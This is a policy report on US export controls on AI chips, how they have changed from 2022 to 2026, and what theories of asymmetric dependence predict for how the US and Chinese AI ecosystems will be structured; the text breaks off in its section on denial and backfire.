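# The Likely Structure of US and Chinese AI Under Export Controls in the 2030s

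## The two AI ecosystems and three ways they could develop

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI). According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, American developers released 45 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese developers released 31, and no other country reached ten. The two industries developed using many of the same parts. Before 2023, the American chip designer Nvidia held at least 90% of China's market for AI chips, according to Chan's testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

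Since October 2022, the US government has used export controls to try to keep the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. These rules forbid sending an item abroad, or giving access to it, without a government licence. China is building replacements and has imposed its own controls on minerals that foreign industry needs. It is unclear how the two countries' AI industries will fit together in the 2030s, and the answer may differ across parts of the industry.

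### The AI stack

People in the field describe the AI industry as a "stack" of technologies, each resting on the one below. The consultancy BCG explains it with a question typed into a chatbot. The chatbot is an application that passes the question to a model, the trained program that works out an answer. The model runs in a cloud, computers that a company rents out over the internet, and the cloud runs on specialised chips in data centres. The machines that make the chips and the software tools that programmers need to use the chips are two further layers that matter for export controls.

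| Layer | Leading American or allied suppliers | Leading Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Naura, AMEC, SiCarrier |
| Chips | Nvidia (design), TSMC of Taiwan (manufacture) | Huawei (design), SMIC (manufacture) |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent |
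| Software tools | Nvidia's CUDA | Huawei's CANN and MindSpore |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu |
| Applications | ChatGPT | ByteDance's Doubao |

The "American" stack depends on US allies. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but a Taiwanese firm manufactures them with Dutch and Japanese machines, and most of their memory is Korean. Rhodium Group thinks China is the only country with a credible path to supplying nearly the whole stack by itself.

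The controls get most of their force from two items near the bottom. The first is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest chip patterns with very short-wavelength light. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and it cannot sell them to China. Chinese factories instead use older deep-ultraviolet machines and expose the same layer several times, which ruins more chips and makes each working chip more expensive. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan expects commercial use to be years away.

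The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and supplies it with data. Without it, the processor is idle much of the time. According to Rhodium Group, SK Hynix and Samsung hold roughly 85% of the HBM market and Micron holds the rest. US rules ban HBM sales to China. CXMT planned to mass-produce its own version in 2026 but had not yet shown that it could.

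The choice of first layer in an AI stack affects which country seems to be ahead. A stack that begins with chips leaves out raw materials, the layer where China is strongest. Rhodium Group's eight-layer stack includes them as its first layer, and China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic materials.

### What training and running a model require

Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models. A model consists of numerical weights. During pre-training, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Pre-training takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training then improves the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding correct answers, and takes less compute but more human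 labour than pre-training.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, uses chips every time somebody asks it something. Inference now takes more computing power because newer models write long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and because software agents call a model many times during a task. A chip shortage therefore limits both the models a country can train and the number of people and firms it can serve. Over time, it also holds back talent. Rhodium Group points out that a lab with few chips runs few experiments, and so has fewer chances to develop its own researchers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China's shortfalls in talent, models and applications all stem from its shortage of compute.

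Some developers avoid part of the training cost through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. But because distillation requires a stronger model, developers cannot use it alone to pass the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached so far.

Others start from an open-weight model, one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) defines a fully open-source model as one whose developer also releases the code and the training data. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most leading American models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's own service or a cloud provider.

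### Three outcomes and their signs

In *convergence*, both ecosystems reach similar capability by similar methods and share many suppliers, tools and models. In *decoupling*, each runs on its own stack and neither relies on the other in any important layer. In *partial divergence*, they separate in some layers and stay linked in others. An outside observer could check layer by layer which of these is happening.

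| Layer | Sign of convergence | Sign of partial divergence | Sign of decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML sells EUV machines to Chinese factories | Chinese factories run on older foreign machines and foreign servicing | New Chinese factories make advanced chips with Chinese machines only |
| Chips and memory | Leading Chinese labs train on current Nvidia chips | They train on Nvidia chips and run the models on Huawei's | They train and run on Chinese chips with Chinese HBM |
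| Data centres and cloud | Each side's labs rent freely from the other's clouds | Chinese labs rent American chips in third countries | Chinese labs use only Chinese-equipped data centres |
| Software tools | The same code runs well on both sides' chips | Shared open-source tools sit on top of incompatible chip software | New Chinese models ship with code for Chinese chips only |
| Models | Firms in each country use the other's best models | American firms use Chinese open-weight models, while American closed models stay out of China | Each government shuts out the other's models |
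| Applications | The same products lead in both markets | One product uses a different model in each market | Neither side's products have users in the other's market |

Partial divergence describes the AI stack as a whole, so its column shows each layer as partly separate and partly linked. The scenario would also hold if some layers were completely separate and others closely linked.

The chip row is the one to watch at present. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, fits the middle column because the company tuned it to run on Huawei's Ascend chips but, according to BCG, trained it at least partly on Nvidia designs. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but still struggling with training. That has begun to change. Engineers at China Telecom report in *TeleChat to Xing4*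 (2026) that they pretrained a model with 285 billion weights on 8,192 Ascend cards. DeepSeek also plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). If it does, that would be a stronger sign of change than China Telecom's model, because DeepSeek is one of China's leading labs and has more to lose from using a worse chip.

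The China Telecom work also shows how separation in hardware can spread to model design. The Ascend 910C is good at multiplying matrices but comparatively weak in other arithmetic and in memory bandwidth. The engineers therefore gave their network 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, and training ran about 10% faster. BCG expects this sort of tuning to make it increasingly expensive to move a model from one side's hardware to the other's, even where the law allows it.

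However, Huawei also wants its chips to work with widely used tools, because that is the quickest way to get people to use them. It has contributed a plug-in to vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, so that new models work on Ascend chips with little extra effort. One of its engineers explained this at an event that *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) covered in the state-run Global Times.

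### Capability and separation are different questions

Public argument about the "AI race" tends to conflate the capability gap with structural separation. The capability gap is how long the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, and structural separation is how little the two countries' AI stacks depend on each other. A large or small gap can occur with high or low separation.

| | Small capability gap | Large capability gap |
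|---|---|---|
| **Stacks linked** | Chinese labs trail by months and still rely on foreign chips, memory and machines | Chinese labs still rely on foreign suppliers, who may sell them only old or few chips, and fall years behind |
| **Stacks separate** | China trains near-frontier models on its own chips, which it makes with its own machines | China supplies itself at every layer, with weaker chips, and falls years behind |

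The present is closest to the top left, though the links are already weaker than in 2022. Other countries show that the top row is possible in practice. BCG puts the French developer Mistral about three to ten months behind the frontier, while the European Union is still trying to secure compute that does not depend on American cloud companies. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building large data centres with American partners but have no frontier lab of their own.

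Convergence, as defined above, occurs only in the top-left cell. Decoupling covers the whole bottom row, so a Chinese model catching up or falling back is weak evidence of whether decoupling is under way. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, uses a technique that reportedly makes training about 25% more efficient for less than 2% extra compute. That may narrow the gap, but it doesn't change Moonshot's suppliers. Beijing's requirement that state-funded data centres use only domestic chips, by contrast, cuts a link between the ecosystems without improving any model.

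The two ecosystems affect each other. Washington is considering further limits on distillation and on Chinese access to American chips. Rhodium Group expects such limits to test how much Chinese labs depend on American inputs to stay close to the frontier. Nobody can yet determine this from the models themselves.

### Who depends on whom today

In the table below, the chip figure comes from Chan, who cites the market researcher IDC. The entry on models comes from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which worked with the House's select committee on China to investigate American firms' use of Chinese AI. The rest comes from Rhodium Group.

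| Who depends | On what | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| China | Foreign AI chips | Chinese chips had nearly 41% of China's market in 2025; foreign chips had the rest |
| China | Foreign HBM | Three Korean and American firms control the world market |
| China | Foreign chipmaking machines | Foreign firms have about three quarters of China's market |
| United States | Chinese minerals and magnets | China leads the refining of 19 of 20 strategic materials |
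| United States | Chinese open-weight models | Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, are among the users |

Exploiting these dependences would cause harm at different speeds. A factory that loses servicing for its foreign machines degrades over time. An International Energy Agency estimate cited by Rhodium Group puts the average time to open a new rare-earth mine outside China at about eight years, so China will keep its leverage over rare earths through at least the 2020s. Chipmaking machines also contain rare-earth magnets, which China could withhold in response to tighter controls on the machines.

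Sources disagree about how much the last row matters. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to the Huawei telecoms equipment that Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. It argues that models are worse because a firm can rename one and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Rhodium Group thinks lock-in is hard to achieve with models, since switching between them is far easier than replacing hardware and many companies already run several side by side. Rhodium Group's argument is stronger for a company that knows which models it is running. Beijing also cannot recall a model that someone has already downloaded. It could withhold the next one, however, and the committee notes reports that it has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

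### Why both governments treat AI as a military matter

Frontier models are general-purpose, so those built for civilian use also have military uses. Hacking is the clearest case so far. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically on cyber material, and the skill emerged as general ability rose. After Anthropic released a version with safeguards in June, the US government used an export control order to suspend access for every foreign national. By September, according to the House committee, an American developer had found that an open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company already under US trade restrictions, could build complete cyberattack tools at a level comparable to an early version of Mythos.

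Zhou Hongyi, head of the Chinese security company 360, describes the same episode as "one-way transparency", in which the United States can see the vulnerabilities in Chinese systems but China cannot see those in American ones. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack, though he considers Beijing's main aim economic. At the same hearing, Yusuf Mahmood went further, arguing that technology stolen from American firms feeds directly into China's military.

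The same chips can be used for civilian and military AI, so US export controls restrict compute itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. Morrison Foerster's legal summary *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes their purpose as limiting the compute Chinese companies can obtain for both civilian and military frontier models.

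### What evidence can bear on the 2030s

If DeepSeek trains V5 on Ascend chips, we would know who designed the processors, but not who supplied the memory or the machines used to print the chips. Finding that out would require trade data and production counts, which miss smuggled goods. Benchmark tests would measure how good V5 is, not who supplied its hardware. Download counts would show how many people adopted the model, but not how hard it would be for them to stop using it.

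All of that describes the present. Legal texts set what a company may sell this year, but they change quickly. The November 2026 rule on renting chips in foreign data centres took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. Theories of economic dependence and the record of past embargoes cover decades, which is the right span, but the cases are few and concern other technologies. Government plans show intent, such as the Chinese State Council's target for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration of the economy by 2027, but Rhodium Group calls that target vague and difficult to quantify. The choices of third parties such as the Gulf states show whether a buyer can still use both the US and Chinese stacks, though their wealth and American ties make them unusual buyers.

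Rhodium Group has written two scenarios for 2035, "Winning" and "Game Over", as deliberate extremes to support its case for an allied technology coalition. They help trace how one development might lead to another, but they don't establish how likely either scenario is.

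## What US export rules forbid and how they have changed

An American export control describes the controlled item, lists the destinations and buyers for which exporters need a licence, and sets out how officials should judge applications. BIS can tighten or loosen any one of these parts without changing the others. It has done both since the start of 2025, on one occasion within ten days.

### How a control works

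The Export Administration Regulations give each controlled item a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and the multiplication cancels out most of that advantage. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for some slower chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

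Most of the chip rules apply to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A licence requirement can also depend on the buyer or the intended use. The Entity List, for example, names companies that exporters may not supply without a licence.

When an export requires a licence, the review policy affects how likely BIS is to grant it. BIS refuses an application under a presumption of denial unless the exporter shows good reason for an exception, whereas under case-by-case review it considers each application on its merits. Switching between these policies can open or close a market without any change to the list of controlled items.

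The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to sales it would not normally cover, such as a Taiwanese factory's sale of its chips to a Chinese customer. The version that BIS (2025) published in January 2025 covers an advanced chip made abroad if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory or a major component of it is itself a product of such technology. Since the leading chip factories all use American tools, the rule covers nearly every advanced chip that China might import. It would not cover chips from a Chinese factory that used only Chinese machines and software, so the rule gives the US less power as China replaces foreign equipment.

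### Three rounds of tightening, 2022 to 2024

The first large package came in October 2022 and covered both AI chips and the machines that make them. A second package reinforced it in October 2023. BIS said both were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture its own. The 2023 package also introduced an ownership test, under which a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needed a licence even for an office in another country.

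In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added controls on high-bandwidth memory and on more chipmaking machines. It also created new foreign direct product rules, which BIS intended to impair advanced chip production in countries of concern.

All three packages restricted China further. The record since then is mixed.

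| Date | Change | Effect on access to American technology |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce it | Looser |
| September 2025 | BIS extends the Entity List to affiliates | Tighter |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the affiliates rule for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS opens case-by-case review for H200-class chips | Looser |
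| May 2026 | BIS confirms the licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad | Tighter |
| 9 November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension of the affiliates rule | Looser |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access | Tighter |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for advanced chips sent almost anywhere, with exceptions for most legitimate trade. Companies from a short list of favoured countries could have received chips after certifying how they would use them. A small buyer outside the restricted countries could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, the first time BIS had applied a chip-style control to a model.

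No American chip control has had a wider scope than this rule, but it never took practical effect. Exporters had until mid-May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply. That month, after protests from industry and US partners, BIS said it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights, in November 2026.

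### The rule on affiliates

A company on the Entity List can try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In September 2025 BIS closed that route with a rule that automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the rule adds together the stakes of several listed owners and counts indirect ownership. In an example from Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, one listed company owns 35% of a firm and another owns 15%, so the restrictions apply because the total is 50%. If that firm owns half of a fourth company, they apply to the fourth company too.

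The affiliates rule lasted about six weeks. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China agreed to suspend its October restrictions on rare earths and permanent magnets, and the United States suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). BIS set the rule to return automatically in November 2026, but days before that deadline, its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the return to 10 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the delay in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with Beijing.

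Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that Beijing would likewise suspend its own controls on 16 American organisations for two more months from 10 November. The affiliates rule has become something to trade in negotiations, and its future depends more on the talks than on how often Chinese companies buy through subsidiaries.

The suspension matters less than the rule's scope might suggest. BIS estimated that it would save exporters 245 licence applications over the year, though that figure leaves out sales that companies would have abandoned without applying. Kharon points out that dealing with a subsidiary that acts as a front for a listed company probably remains illegal despite the suspension.

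### The H200 rule of January 2026

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny any application to send advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can pass between the processor and its memory. BIS lists the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The presumption of denial still applied to chips at or above either limit.

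To get the easier review, an exporter has to certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders as a result;
- factories will not divert capacity from chips for American users;
- the chips are not for military use, and no military user will reach them remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from every shipment.

The rule also caps volume. For each product, the total TPP sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP shipped to US customers since the product went on sale in the United States. If US customers had bought a million H200s, China could receive up to half a million. The allowance for a chip stops growing once US customers move to newer models, and the policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Unless BIS updates the limits, the concession will therefore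 be worth less each year.

The easier review covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments from third countries, and shipments to Chinese companies' data centres elsewhere, still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company is therefore more likely to get a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in Kuala Lumpur. This keeps US and Chinese AI hardware linked but encourages Chinese companies to install the chips in China.

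Under one licence condition, if a Chinese buyer rents out the H200s, neither the buyer nor its customers may share model weights trained on them with anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Most leading Chinese labs release open-weight models, and this condition, read literally, would stop them from releasing any they train on H200s rented in China. The rule does not set out how BIS would detect a breach.

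BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. Under the rule, officials may approve these applications but do not have to, and Beijing can discourage its companies from buying, so the number of H200s China has received cannot be inferred from the rule alone.

### Chinese companies outside China

The end of the AI Diffusion Rule left a gap that BIS apparently had not intended. In January 2025, the rule had moved the ownership test from another part of the regulations into its new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing that requirement four months later, some exporters wondered whether the ownership test still applied. If it didn't, a Chinese company could lawfully import the best Nvidia chips into a data centre in any country without a separate licence requirement.

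BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, told exporters that the test still applied. Data centres that were otherwise following the rules could keep using the chips they already had. The guidance removed an argument that some exporters may have relied on for a year, but it created no new law.

The controls did not stop a Chinese lab from renting chips that someone else owned in a third country, because BIS had issued an opinion in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. It reasoned that no controlled item moved, and it confirmed that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein traces this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

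### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It leaves the old opinion formally in place but regulates the chips that data centres use to provide remote access. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any country if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another D:5 country. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

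"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. Pre-training a frontier model takes many times more, so a Chinese lab could not train a leading model while staying under the threshold. The threshold will also cover many companies that only want to run models for their customers.

BIS anticipated several ways around the threshold. An operator cannot stay below it by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several sites if those sites share resources and balance their workloads as one system. If an operator imports chips for a permitted customer and later wants to rent them to a Chinese one, it needs a licence for the change of use. The *de minimis* exemption, which usually frees foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content from US control, does not apply under the rule.

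A potentially large exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. But a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, so the data centre will have to find out which one its customer is using it for.

#### Five more countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted to forbidden buyers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to this list. BIS has also warned governments that they may face import restrictions or new licence requirements if they tolerate evasion.

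Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The American company still needs permission to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers, because the remote-access control applies everywhere.

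#### Chip design

A Chinese company can also get advanced chips by designing them itself and paying a foreign factory to make them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out checks for chip factories and the firms that package finished chips. If a customer is not an approved or authorised designer, the factory must presume that the customer's advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless evidence shows otherwise.

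The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption, and which ones remain depends on where the designer and its ultimate parent are based. The rule gives Washington more control over Chinese designers that use factories in third countries, and it makes those designers more dependent on Chinese factories such as SMIC's.

#### The 90-day deadline

Data centres that already supplied significant compute to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could revise the threshold or the way operators must add up linked sites. The firm advises companies to consider commenting on both.

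Politics partly explains the rule's timing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stepped down days earlier in a scandal that partly concerned an associate at the Chinese company Megaspeed. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that the associate helped arrange $12 billion of chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have reached China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. But Wiley Rein call the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal may have affected its date more than its contents.

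### Bills in Congress

Two pending bills could make parts of this system more durable. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would add remote access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that gives BIS its main powers. BIS could then regulate compute rentals directly. The bill would give the November rule a firmer legal basis, but a later administration could still decide not to use the power.

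The MATCH Act would press allied governments, chiefly the Dutch and the Japanese, to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking machines to China. If they did not, it would extend US rules to their companies' machines. This could change the industry's structure more than another chip rule would, because Chinese factories still depend on foreign machines and servicing. Both bills lapse if they have not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

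### How long the rules are likely to last

BIS can change its rules quickly because the 2018 act lets it issue them without notice or public comment. The January 2026 and November rules each took effect on the day they were published. Control over policy has also moved within the government. BIS issued the November rule, but BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The Treasury Secretary also speaks for the administration on the trade talks with China, so the Treasury is involved in both tightening controls and offering to relax them.

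Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend despite these reversals, with BIS expanding its controls "in fits and starts" since 2022. The record partly supports this view. The restrictions on Nvidia's best chips have continued under a new president, and the ownership test has outlasted the rule that contained it. But four years is a short period for projecting a trend into the 2030s, and the H200 rule relaxed the system's central restriction, on selling powerful AI chips to China.

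Washington will probably still control some AI hardware in the 2030s, but the 21,000 TPP limit, the 50% cap and the 12 million TPP threshold may not still apply. No rule now in force is a safe basis for predicting what Chinese labs will be able to buy or rent by then. This uncertainty also gives the labs a reason to prepare their software for Huawei's chips even while American ones are available, since a company that can lawfully buy H200s this year may lose access before it has finished building its next data centre.

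## What theories of one-sided dependence predict

A Chinese lab that prepares its software for Huawei's chips while it can still buy Nvidia's does extra work to reduce a political risk. The risk comes from asymmetric dependence, a relation in which one side would lose much more than the other if trade stopped. Economists and political scientists have studied such risks since the 1940s. Their theories explain why the less dependent side gains power from the relation, and why that power tends to shrink when a government uses it.

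### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic idea of one-sided dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), using Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours as a leading example. The book drew little attention at first, according to the economist Barry Eichengreen, but the field of geoeconomics now builds on it.

Hirschman distinguished two ways trade makes a country powerful. The *supply effect* is that imports strengthen the country, including its armed forces. The *influence effect* is that the country can pressure its trading partners by threatening to stop trading with them. The threat is stronger if the partner gains a lot from the trade, if adjusting to its loss would be slow and painful, and if powerful groups in the partner country depend on it for income.

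American chip controls are meant to deny China the supply effect. Offers in trade talks to relax them, as with the affiliates rule, rely on the influence effect. These aims conflict because a government that has already cut off its partner has little left to threaten it with.

Hirschman's point about interest groups also applies when trade is restricted. Chinese labs that want Nvidia's chips are a lobby for open trade, but each year of controls enlarges a rival lobby of Huawei, SMIC and their suppliers, who would lose sales if American chips returned.

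### Sensitivity and vulnerability

A country's imports are a poor measure of how much pressure a supplier can put on it. In *Power and Interdependence*, first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) explain why by distinguishing sensitivity from vulnerability. *Sensitivity* is the harm an outside change does to a country before it changes its policies. *Vulnerability* is the harm that remains after it has changed them. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can switch to its own oil at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

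By this standard, the large foreign share of China's AI chip market shows only that China is sensitive. Its vulnerability depends on how long it would take to make enough good chips at home, and at what cost. China could be very vulnerable to a two-year cutoff but much less vulnerable to a twelve-year one. Keohane and Nye warn that a government is likely to fail if it exploits another country's sensitivity without considering the underlying vulnerability.

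Even a real advantage may not produce results, because the weaker side may care more about the issue and accept more pain, or be more united. Keohane and Nye argue that in the 1970s Washington could use grain sales to bargain with the Soviet Union only as long as groups that profited from the trade did not control the policy. American chip companies have a similar stake today, and their protests helped to end the AI Diffusion Rule. The target can also retaliate, as Beijing has with rare earths.

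### Hubs and chokepoints

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at networks instead of pairs of countries. Many global industries run through a few hubs, because large suppliers have lower costs and customers prefer the network that everyone else uses. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies have done both with SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments.

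AI hardware fits this pattern well, with ASML and TSMC among its hubs. A government also needs institutions that can give orders to a hub, and the US government has BIS and the foreign direct product rule. Its licensing system also has a panopticon effect, because exporters have to report some of the chips they send abroad.

American control is vulnerable because the most important hubs are on allied territory. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants that still resist parts of the American controls. Farrell and Newman expect rapid change in a network to come from disaffected US allies, who are better placed than adversaries to control hubs or set up alternatives. If the Dutch government stopped cooperating, that might help China's chip supply more than years of work on the Shenzhen prototype.

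The theory also predicts that this sort of control will not work in markets with too many sellers for a single point of control, such as oil. Open-weight models resemble oil in this respect. Chip controls may slow the training of future models, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, but they cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing weights it has already trained.

Farrell and Newman argue that states stay in a network only while it benefits them more than it harms them. Their example is ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that Washington cut off from its American suppliers in 2018. The ban appears to have made the Chinese government rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers, four years before the first large package of AI chip controls.

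### The substitution condition

A simple calculation shows when a buyer should leave a foreign supplier. Let *c* be the extra yearly cost of buying from a domestic supplier, *p* the chance of a foreign cutoff in a given year, and *L* the loss if the cutoff happens. The buyer should switch when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c* / *L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that buying from a domestic supplier costs an extra 1 per year and a cutoff would cause a loss of 5. The buyer should switch to the domestic supplier if it thinks the yearly chance of a cutoff is above 20%. At 10%, the expected loss is 0.5, which is less than the extra cost, but at 30% it is 1.5, which is more. This assumes that the buyer cares only about average outcomes and that domestic supply is safe.

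The threshold moves when the costs or losses change:

| Illustrative case | Extra cost | Loss | Switch above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| The buyer has a stockpile of foreign chips | 1 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The domestic supplier has improved | 0.5 | 5 | 10% |
| A government counts losses to the whole economy | 1 | 10 | 10% |

The third row shows why a switch can be hard to undo. Suppose tighter controls raise the chance of a cutoff from 15% to 25%. Buyers leave Nvidia for Huawei, and their money helps Huawei halve its cost disadvantage. If Washington then relaxes the controls and the chance falls back to 15%, the buyers stay with Huawei, because their threshold for leaving Nvidia is now 10%.

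The last row shows why Beijing may want companies to switch before they want to. At a 15% chance of a cutoff, the company expects to lose 0.75, which is less than the extra cost of 1 for switching, so it stays with its foreign supplier. The government expects the economy to lose 1.5, so it would prefer the company to switch. A subsidy of slightly more than 0.25 would get the company to do so, as would an order such as the requirement that state-funded data centres use domestic chips. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter article from May, describes Beijing blocking the chips that Washington had spent years deciding whether to sell.

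Frequent reversals in US policy are especially harmful by this logic because they keep the perceived chance of a cutoff high even in years when China can buy. An analysis in Lawfare calls this potentially "the worst of both worlds", since China gets advanced technology intermittently while American companies lose a stable market. There is some evidence that companies respond to controls this way. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that the controls prompted a broad separation of American and Chinese supply chains.

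By the same condition, American firms that use Chinese open-weight models do better to keep using them than to switch before a cutoff. Suppose that moving to an American model would cost a firm 1 a year, and that losing access to future Chinese models would cost it only 0.5 because it would keep the copy it had downloaded. Switching in advance would then not be justified even if a cutoff were certain. American firms will probably keep using Chinese models unless Washington bans the practice.

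### When there is nothing to switch to

The condition assumes that a domestic supplier can deliver. If none can, the extra cost is effectively infinite, and the buyer will not switch however likely a cutoff is.

The more realistic problem is a limit on quantity. Suppose Chinese buyers want 100 units of compute and domestic factories can make 30. If the chance of a cutoff rises to 50%, every buyer would prefer a domestic chip, but 70 units of demand still have to go to foreign suppliers or go unmet. Buyers can bid up the price of the 30 units, but that won't increase supply this year if the factories lack machines or memory.

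A lab can often compensate for a weaker chip by using more chips, more electricity and more engineering time. China Telecom's work on Ascend cards shows that China has a domestic alternative, but not that it can make enough of these cards for all its leading labs.

The condition is therefore met at some layers of the stack but not others. Chinese buyers should switch to domestic products first where these already work at a moderate extra cost, as with chips for inference. They should remain dependent where no Chinese supplier can deliver, as with EUV machines and, for now, enough high-bandwidth memory. This partial divergence could turn into decoupling if the threat of a cutoff leads to enough investment to remove the remaining shortages.

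### Denial and backfire

According to the denial argument, controls keep compute from China during the years that matter most. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) contends that the controls were always meant to slow and shrink China's progress at the frontier, not end it. It points out that Huawei's chips have less memory bandwidth, slower connections between chips and less mature software than Nvidia's. Without EUV machines, and with restricted access to older ones, China cannot mass-produce a comparable chip.

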